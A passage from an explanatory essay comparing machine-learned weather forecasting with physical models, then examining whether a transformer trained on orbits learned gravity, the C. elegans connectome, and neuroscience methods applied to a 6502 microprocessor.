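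During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later, commonly six hours. ERA5 supplies both the starting state and the target. To forecast ten days ahead in 40 six-hour steps, a user gives the network the latest analysis and feeds each prediction back in as the next input. *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced Google DeepMind's model of that name, reported that the model beat the most accurate operational single forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 targets. The model produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

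ECMWF built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *MAUSAM* (2025), ECMWF trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and then fine-tuned it on the centre's operational analyses. It became operational on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it outperforms ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), for the vast majority of variables and lead times.

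GraphCast and the first AIFS each give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If the same starting conditions lead to a high of 36 or 42 degrees with equal probability, a forecast of 39 has an expected squared error of 9, compared with 18 for a forecast of 42. Training therefore pushes the network towards 39, even though the actual high would be either 36 or 42.

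Ensemble networks avoid this. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion: it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one possible future state, so different noise gives a different forecast. The ensemble version of AIFS instead learns by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For ensemble members x and an outcome y, this is

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ average |x − x′|,

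where the second average runs over all pairs of members. Lower is better. If the outcome is 42, a single forecast of 39 scores 3. A large ensemble with half its members at 36 and half at 42 scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) found that a network trained in this way was more skilful than ECMWF's physical ensemble for most variables, both near the ground and higher up.

These networks use little energy to run. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) describes AIFS as about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports a saving of about 200 times per forecast for a version that forecasts several weeks ahead. Neither comparison covers a complete forecasting system, because AIFS still starts from an analysis that the physical model helped to make.

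By 2026 learned forecasts were a regular service. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF began running a 51-member AIFS ensemble alongside the physical one (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026 it upgraded the IFS and both versions of AIFS, and stopped its experimental runs of outside networks. The new single-forecast AIFS also predicts ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF reports that it predicts both better than the upgraded physical model does.

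Learned models do not always forecast better than physical ones. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared two ECMWF ensembles, the learned AIFS and the physical IFS, at weather stations. Without correction, the AIFS was about 4.6 per cent worse in CRPS than the IFS at one day ahead and 3.7 per cent worse at ten. After statistical correction for each ensemble's past errors, the AIFS was better in the tropics, while the IFS mostly remained better farther north.

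### Storms and heat beyond the training data

Severe storms and record heat are rare, so a network's training data may contain nothing quite like the next such event. A physical model should handle this distribution shift better, because the same equations apply on a mild day and in a heatwave.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues deliberately created such a shift in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* (2025). They trained five versions of the FourCastNet network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data. For another, they removed every sample containing a tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, the three strongest categories. For others, they removed samples with such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

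All versions of the network were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without any major cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. The usual accuracy scores did not reveal this failure because cyclones cover so little of the globe. The versions trained without major storms in only one ocean basin kept some skill at forecasting them there. The network could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it could not infer how strong storms behave from weak ones.

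Learned models can have trouble with storms that behave unusually, as well as with unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested the network Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall, but worse when a storm made a rare sudden turn, as Typhoon Khanun did in 2023.

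In April 2026 Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published a much larger test, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected local records for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. According to Physics World, the 2020 sample alone contained 162,751 heat records. The networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi did worse on these events than HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physical model. The networks forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Zhang told the University of Geneva that the networks behaved as if they had "an implicit ceiling" at the extremes in their training data.

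Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair. The networks learned by minimising squared error, so they forecast an average of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts one possible outcome. In the example above, if the local record is 40 degrees, a network that always predicts 39 will never forecast a record, however well it has learned the odds, while a single physical run will forecast one about half the time.

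That explains why such networks forecast too few records, but it explains less well why their errors are larger on days when a record falls. On days that reach 42, the forecast of 39 is wrong by 3 degrees. A single run that gives 36 or 42 at random is wrong by 6 or 0, so its root-mean-square error is larger, at 4.2 degrees. If HRES still had smaller errors on those days, some of its advantage probably came from something else, such as its finer grid.

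Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They used temperatures over land in 2022 and counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. The learned ensembles were WeatherGen, which is based on GenCast, and Google's WeatherNext 2. They tested the physical ensemble both raw and with a standard statistical correction based on its past errors.

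The table gives the results for records. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. The first two columns cover forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all lead times.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over raw IFS | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every member |
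|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles were better than the raw physical one at every lead time, partly because the physical ensemble's members were too similar and too cool. The statistical correction, a black-box model, reduced the share of record temperatures that were hotter than every member's forecast about as much as replacing the physical model with a network did. But it also made the ensemble forecast too many records, and its probabilities remained less accurate than the networks'.

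The result covers only one year and one kind of extreme. The main test treats ECMWF's operational analyses as the truth, and developers had fine-tuned operational versions of both networks on analyses of this kind. Checks against weather stations gave the same ranking, however. The result does not contradict the cyclone experiment, because a temperature that is a record for London in July may be ordinary in Madrid, and the training data for a global network include many such days. Sun and colleagues withheld strong storms in all regions from the training data, and nobody has yet repeated that test on the newer ensembles.

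The results for cyclones were more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) selected 178 tropical cyclones and measured how closely each ensemble's predicted positions clustered around the true one. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 did better than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast for 78 per cent. Both also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but the peak winds they forecast were too weak for much of the period, while the physical ensemble's stayed within about 10 per cent of the reference.

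### What the learned models draw on

The weak winds probably come in part from the physical model's errors, which the networks learned from their training data. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the range of storm strengths in the forecasts stayed close to that in ERA5, even though developers had fine-tuned both networks on ECMWF's operational analyses, in which cyclone winds are stronger.

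*FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes most current networks as "essentially reanalysis emulators". Assimilation uses a physical model's relationships to fill the gaps between instruments, so a reanalysis contains physics that the raw observations lack. *Learning from nature* (2025) points out that networks then learn those relationships from the data.

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) trained part of WeatherNext 3, Google's operational successor to WeatherNext 2, directly on readings from weather stations, ships and buoys. The forecasts initially had strong biases in places with few readings, including the Andes and the Himalayas. The team then added 2,000 artificial stations at random locations for each hour, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. This greatly reduced the biases without lowering accuracy at real stations that the team had kept out of training.

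Most networks also need a physical model every time they run. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) include a diagram of ECMWF's operations in which observations pass through 4D-Var before reaching either the IFS or AIFS. ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade of the IFS therefore caused a small distribution shift in the inputs to AIFS. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS on trial data from the new version, and its *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports a clear improvement over the unchanged network. Rasp and colleagues took the same precaution with WeatherNext 3.

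ECMWF is also testing whether networks can do without the physical model altogether. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes a network trained only on past readings from satellites and conventional instruments, with no reanalysis as input or target. McNally, Lessig and colleagues call the results the first skilful medium-range forecasts made purely from observations. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows* (2026) describes a newer system, AIFS-DOP, which forecasts from the previous two days of observations. A longer window gives the network more evidence about places that no instrument is currently measuring.

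ECMWF researchers used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, Meteorological Technology International reports. The reconstruction contains realistic jet streams, storm tracks and El Niño events. The researchers also found that its winds were consistent with the pressure patterns and the Earth's rotation, although nobody had given the network the physical laws that relate them. But the grid is coarse, at about 112 kilometres. Hurricanes are too weak, the air in dry regions is too humid, and some features are smoother than in ERA5. ECMWF says that ERA5 and its planned successor, ERA6, will remain the basis for training. Systems that produce global forecasts directly from observations also still perform significantly worse than operational physical models, according to Microsoft's *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*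 (2026).

A century of work on physical models improved forecasts decade after decade, then supplied the training data and starting states for neural networks that few of the people who did the work can have foreseen. Those networks now beat the physical model on most ordinary days, and apparently on record heat as well, at a tiny fraction of the running cost. In the terms of Wentworth's argument, this makes b, the cost of a forecast without understanding, look very small, but only because others have already developed the understanding. A weather service can now issue good global forecasts without solving the equations itself. ECMWF cannot yet stop solving them, because most learned models, including its own, would lose their starting states. Systems that use only observations could remove that dependence if they catch up. The reasons to keep running the physical model would then be its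 other uses, such as forecasting storms stronger than any on record or tracing an error over Europe to missing wind measurements in the Pacific.

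## Planetary orbits: a network that predicts them without learning gravity

The success of learned weather models leaves open whether a network that predicts a physical system well has also learned its physics. Planetary orbits are a better test, because one short law governs them and astronomers predicted them well for centuries before anyone knew that law.

### From circles to a force law

Around AD 150 the astronomer Claudius Ptolemy described a system in which each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle. With the right sizes and speeds, the circles reproduce the loops that planets appear to make against the stars. Astronomers used them for more than 1,200 years to calculate where a planet would appear on a given date. But each planet needed its own circles, so fitting Jupiter's did not help astronomers fit Saturn's.

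Johannes Kepler spent about ten years studying the motion of Mars. One early attempt, with a circular orbit, gave the planet's direction from the Sun to within about two arcminutes, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, but he abandoned it because the distances it implied were wrong. The laws he published between 1609 and 1619 state that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of half the ellipse's length. The third law relates the planets' orbits to one another, so the relative size of an orbit can be calculated from its period, which Ptolemy's circles did not allow. For example, Jupiter takes 11.9 years to go round the Sun, so its orbit must be 11.9^(2/3), or 5.2, times the size of the Earth's.

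In 1687 Isaac Newton published a law for the force between any two bodies:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's third law already hints at the r². A planet on a circular orbit with period T accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T², and since T² grows as r³, the acceleration must fall as 1/r². Newton's law also applies to things that are not planets. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so it should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/60², or 0.0027, metres per second squared, and its distance and monthly period give the same figure. Astronomers could now weigh the Sun, calculate the paths of comets and allow for the planets' pulls on one another. In 1846 they found Neptune by working out which unseen planet would explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Few investments in understanding have had a higher carry-over.

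For a single planet orbiting a star, however, Newton's law gives the same path as Kepler's laws, so accurate forecasts would not show which a forecaster had used. The difference appears only in a new task, such as finding the force.

### The orbit experiment

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran this comparison on a transformer. They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each, drawing orbit shapes from a distribution based on known planets around other stars. They left out the gravitational pull between planets, so Kepler's laws describe the training data exactly.

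The researchers represented each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, either a week or six months apart, of the positions of the star and its planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated every bin as a token, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were very accurate, even for systems that were not in the training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would not move, and at the longest range tested it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

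To find out what these predictions were based on, the researchers devised a test they call an inductive-bias probe. A few examples always fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its existing tendency to pick some of those rules over others. A physicist who saw a few numbers attached to orbits would try rules involving mass, distance and speed. If the network has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should extrapolate from the same quantities, which make up the state of the system.

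The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the correct answer was a different simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means they trained it a little further on the new task, and then had all 100 copies give answers for the same new orbits. If the state guides the extrapolation, two orbits in nearly the same state should receive similar answers from every copy, and two orbits in very different states should not. For comparison, they fitted a simple model, the oracle, that received the true state. Unlike the oracle, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

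Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict force itself. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They passed its answers to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, and repeated the search on five samples.

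| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When the researchers gave the same program the oracle's outputs, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

They concluded that the network applies a different law to each sample, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the samples were random draws from the same set of answers. More likely, no short formula fits the answers, so each search ended on a different formula that fit poorly.

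The network also had a disadvantage in the magnitude test that the oracle did not. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its own path, so the network could not infer the mass from the coordinates. The researchers partly compensated by including two correct values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula from that network was m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

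In a smaller test, the researchers gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit with ten correct force values and asked for the rest, without saying that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, so they failed to recognise where it applied.

### A line of lily pads and a board game

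The probe gives clearer results when a system has a limited number of states. Two tests used such systems. The first used a lattice, a row of up to five positions along which something moves left, moves right or stays. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this to working out which lily pad a frog is on by listening to it call out each jump. The second used the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on sequences of moves, and in both tests the networks predicted legal next moves more than 99 per cent of the time.

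The probe yields two scores, each from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). The first measures whether sequences that lead to the same state get the same answer, and the second measures whether sequences that lead to different states get different answers. The networks scored well with few lattice positions, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. At five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while the LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

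When the researchers fine-tuned a network trained on Othello to output the whole board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the legal moves were the same. They had been trained to predict legal moves, and they had learned about as much of the board as that requires. Similarly, a network trained on orbits could predict a planet's path by learning the ellipse without learning the force that produces it.

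But the Othello results are also a reason to be careful with the probe. A transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, no worse than the trained one on the first measure and better on the second. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to report which colour had more pieces, the trained network was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent. Training on moves had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the probe's scores did not reflect.

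### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may destroy what it is meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged and fits a weighted sum of its activations to the quantity of interest. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range, the linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had weakened the traces of speed and distance in the deeper layers but left those of mass intact.

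Internò and colleagues put this down to narrow data, since every star in the fine-tuning set had the same mass. That could explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system. It explains the strange formulas less convincingly, because for those Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems whose stars varied in mass.

Fine-tuning can also lead to the opposite error, suggesting that a network had already learned something it hadn't. In a simulated supernova, the networks predicted badly and a linear probe found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. A fine-tuned network still reached a correlation of 0.71 with that energy, because it had learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

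Vafa and colleagues had pointed out before this dispute that linear probes have a weakness too. Many quantities may be readable from a network's activations, and a probe can't show which ones the network uses. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes the same disagreement over Othello networks. Some researchers found that the board positions read out by probes affect the network's behaviour, while others found that its representation of the board was fragmented.

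Internò and colleagues also report that symbolic regression on their probe's output recovered the inverse-square law. The formula they give contains a 1/r² term, but it is not Newton's law of gravitation because the star's mass appears only in a separate expression added to that term. In Newton's law, the masses multiply 1/r², so doubling the star's mass doubles the force at every distance. In their formula, doubling the star's mass leaves the 1/r² term unchanged.

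*From Observation to Insight* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the orbit experiment, that the obstacle is networks failing to learn mechanisms rather than people failing to read them. That is hard to maintain in full, because the linear probe found information about force in the network. It is still unknown whether the network used this information to predict orbits. Researchers could help settle this by changing the activations that carry the force and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

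### Changing the input, the architecture and the data

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with unrelated random numbers for each bin, so its representations of neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than those of distant ones, and it has to learn how the bins are arranged in space. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

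In a simplified one-dimensional task, more data improved the map, but the gains slowed, and cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more. Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with plain coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse results, because small errors build up when the network uses its own predictions as input. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, and plain coordinates then beat bins at every amount of data tested.

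Even so, the network did not learn Newtonian gravity. When its input was the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, the probe recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. From two positions, a network can continue the planet's motion in a straight line, but to predict the next position correctly it must add the planet's deflection towards the Sun. That deflection is proportional to the acceleration, so the network has little alternative to computing something like a force. The limit also made the forecasts worse, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by noise than a calculation from two. The central body had the same mass in all these simulations, so the network could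 not have learned how force depends on mass.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins but gave positions relative to the star. They also added a training task on how the activations for one planet change from one observation to the next. They then fine-tuned the networks on 25 force values per orbit and scored the direction of the predicted forces by the cosine of their angle to the true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The average over 16 cases rose from 0.34 for the ordinary network to 0.54, though each network was trained only once. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the gain must have come from the earlier training, so a fine-tuning test measures something about what a network has learned. Another version computed how pairs of bodies move relative to each other. It forecast orbits more accurately but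 did less well on force directions. Neither this study nor that of Liu and colleagues extracted a formula for the force.

Systems with more physics built in have recovered Newton's full law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues cite Pablo Lemos and others, who trained a network on thirty years of real movements of the Sun, planets and major moons. The network's design assumed that these bodies exert forces on one another and obey Newton's laws of motion. Symbolic regression on the trained network then produced the law. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) reached the same law without a forecasting network. It ran symbolic regression in stages that follow the historical route through Kepler's third law and the formula for circular motion, and it calculated the forces from the motions using Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). Both methods therefore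 started with laws of motion that people did not work out until 1687, 78 years after Kepler published his finding that planets move in ellipses.

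## A worm's nervous system and a microprocessor: full access without understanding

In the orbit experiments, researchers could read every weight and activation in the networks but still disagreed about what the networks had learned. Biologists have a similar problem with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm with only 302 neurons. They have had a map of its wiring since 1986, but nobody can yet derive the worm's full range of behaviour from it. One reason is that the map leaves out some of the signals. Even complete data might not be enough, and two researchers tested this possibility on a computer chip from the 1970s.

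### Mapping 302 neurons

In the 1960s the biologist Sydney Brenner, working in Cambridge, wanted to learn how genes build a nervous system and how the nervous system produces behaviour. He chose the worm *C. elegans* because it breeds quickly, behaves in interesting ways and has few enough neurons to map completely. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how Brenner's group made the map. Nichol Thomson cut worms into long series of extremely thin slices, and Eileen Southgate photographed the slices through an electron microscope. John White, who joined in 1969, tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory. He and Southgate traced them by hand instead, marking each neuron with a coloured number on one print after another.

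In 1986, after 15 years of work, White and colleagues published *The structure of the nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, the first complete wiring map, or connectome, of any animal. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, through which electric current passes directly. Another 2,000 connections ran from neurons to muscles.

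The map was useful almost at once for understanding some behaviours. The layout of the motor neurons suggested that one set drives the worm forward and another backward, and White, John Sulston and Martin Chalfie confirmed this by killing each set with a laser. Chalfie and Sulston also killed a group of neurons under the skin that looked like touch sensors, and the worm stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. On the map, the touch neurons in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement and those in the head to the circuit for backward movement, which explains why a worm moves away from a touch. Some of this knowledge carried over to *Ascaris*, a pig parasite 100 times longer, whose motor neurons clearly correspond to the smaller worm's and are large enough for researchers to record from.

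The wiring in the head, which controls most behaviour, was much harder to interpret. The neurons there are so heavily interconnected that a signal could get from almost any one to almost any other in a few steps. Nearly four decades after the map appeared, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the functions of many neurons were still unknown.

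Emmons reports that when later researchers made neurons fluorescent in living worms and compared their shapes with the hand-traced map, they found only one error. Gaps in the map were a bigger problem. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a large gap in the nerve cord along the belly, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming, without justification, that some neurons were typical of others. They added new images and corrected many connections. Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019) published maps of both sexes in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, though they also had to extrapolate across some repetitive regions. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* counts 6,334 connections in the Cook map of the hermaphrodite, the sex White's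 group had mapped, compared with 2,990 in the earlier version.

The 1986 map also combined sections from five worms, one of them a male and one not yet adult, so it could not show how individuals differ. Daniel Witvliet and colleagues have since mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms at ages from birth to adulthood. Mapping has also become faster. With the help of software, Emmons and his colleagues finished mapping the wiring of the male's tail in two years.

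### Signals that the wiring misses

An electron microscope shows where two neurons form a synapse and gives a rough idea of its strength, but it doesn't show whether the synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Researchers can guess which from the genes that the two neurons use, but the guess may be wrong. The neuron AFD, for example, has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

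Neuropeptides, and monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin, can also drift through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that have no synapse with the sender. Brenner liked to tell sceptics, "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!", but even a perfect list of wires would leave out these signals. Researchers have since used gene expression to map monoamine signalling, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps neuropeptide signalling.

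Activating one neuron and watching the others shows more directly how signals travel. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this throughout the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. They immobilised 113 of these worms, aimed a laser at one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the rest. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. For many other pairs, the data were too variable to show whether there was a connection.

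Randi and colleagues needed a simulation to compare these responses with the wiring, because a signal can reach a neuron by many routes at once. They took the strength of each connection from the map, inferred its sign from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly. Over all pairs, however, the R² between prediction and measurement was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

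To find the cause, the team first adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements, without adding connections that were missing from the map. Agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs were probably only part of the problem. Next they repeated the recordings in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and monoamines in the usual way. The wiring predicted signals in these worms better than in normal ones, though still poorly.

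The map misses some effects of a neuron called RID. RID has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the simulation predicted that activating it would not affect the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. But all three responded strongly in normal worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that were reliably connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants, and expects the true number to be higher.

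Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. The modified worms were also less healthy than ordinary ones and crawled at less than a quarter of the normal speed. But part of the mismatch is visible without any simulation, since many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse reliably failed to pass on a signal.

The measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in an unstimulated worm better than the wiring did. They are partly a black-box model, because each one combines all the routes from one neuron to another. A researcher could look up what happens when AVJ becomes active, but would still need the wiring to find which synapse to cut to prevent that effect.

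### Whole-worm simulation in 2026

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* says that more than 25 years of attempts to simulate the worm have had little success, but argues that the task is now possible. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a forum post on why progress stalled, says the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to measure the strengths of the connections, or the thresholds at which neurons respond, in a living worm. The strengths also change as the worm learns.

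OpenWorm, the best-known project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, grew out of a New Year's message on Twitter in 2010. Its February 2026 roadmap starts with a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons and ends with a complete virtual animal of 959 cells. When the roadmap came out, OpenWorm (2026) had published only the first design document for this work, and the others were drafts. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, models that combine the connectome with a simulated body can reproduce specific behaviours. Other models cover only part of the nervous system. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Without any input, the model settles into a state that favours moving forward.

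The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* describes the existing recordings as too small for a model of the whole worm. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests, more optimistically, that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years.

### A processor studied as if it were a brain

The worm data are incomplete, so they can't show whether complete data would be enough for understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, a microprocessor for which the data were complete. This chip and a nearly identical version ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Their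 simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, and it is accurate enough to run the original games.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists commonly use on brains. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's results against that knowledge.

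They began with the equivalent of brain damage, which researchers call ablation in artificial networks. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped only one game for 186. No transistor is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds numbers, and a game probably fails when its opening instructions need that circuit. But a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude from these results that the 186 included *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors.

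Analyzing the wiring was similarly misleading. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, but a program that sorts transistors by their connections divided those in one region into several types, including some that store information and some that reverse a signal. These groups reflected a mixture of local circuits and the chip's overall layout, and they gave little idea of how the chip computes.

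Recording single transistors was no better. Neuroscientists often look for neurons whose firing varies with something in the outside world, such as the brightness of an image. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and found a few transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. They knew that the five they displayed did not directly control brightness. The activity of these transistors probably changed between stages of the game, as did the picture.

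The researchers also compared transistors with one another and found that most pairs were almost uncorrelated. Yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly to predict how often many of them switched at once. Brains show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope it will reveal how neurons interact. On the chip, very simple interactions produced it. Averaging the activity over larger regions produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation and showed little about how information moved through the chip.

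Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, partly worked. It correctly showed that the circuits that decode instructions affect the chip's status bits. But it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed how the other registers are influenced by the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations.

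Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns that varied over time. Some followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, both of which are important parts of the design. But the researchers identified them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Someone without that list would have had no obvious reason to associate any of the patterns with a clock.

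### What an engineer knows

An engineer would describe the chip as a machine that repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out. The instruction set is the list of operations the chip can perform, such as adding two numbers or storing a result. Registers hold the numbers it is currently working on, one byte in each, and the clock is a regular signal that keeps the steps in order. Games such as *Donkey Kong* are lists of instructions in memory outside the processor, so even a perfect description of the processor's transistors would not include them.

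This description works at several levels. The part that does arithmetic contains an adder, which is built partly from one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A one-bit adder receives one binary digit from each number and a carry from the digit to the right. Its sum digit is 1 if an odd number of these inputs are 1, and it passes on a carry if at least two of them are 1. To add 5 and 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary, the rightmost adder receives two 1s, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The other two adders also each output 0 and carry 1, so the result is 1000, or 8.

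Suppose a damaged transistor stops the rightmost adder from passing on its carry. Every sum of two odd numbers then comes out 2 too low, so 5 + 3 gives 6, but other sums, such as 5 + 2, are still correct. If only *Pitfall* adds two odd numbers before its first frame, only *Pitfall* can fail. Someone who knows about the adder can predict this from a single example, while someone with only the lesion results would have to test every new game.

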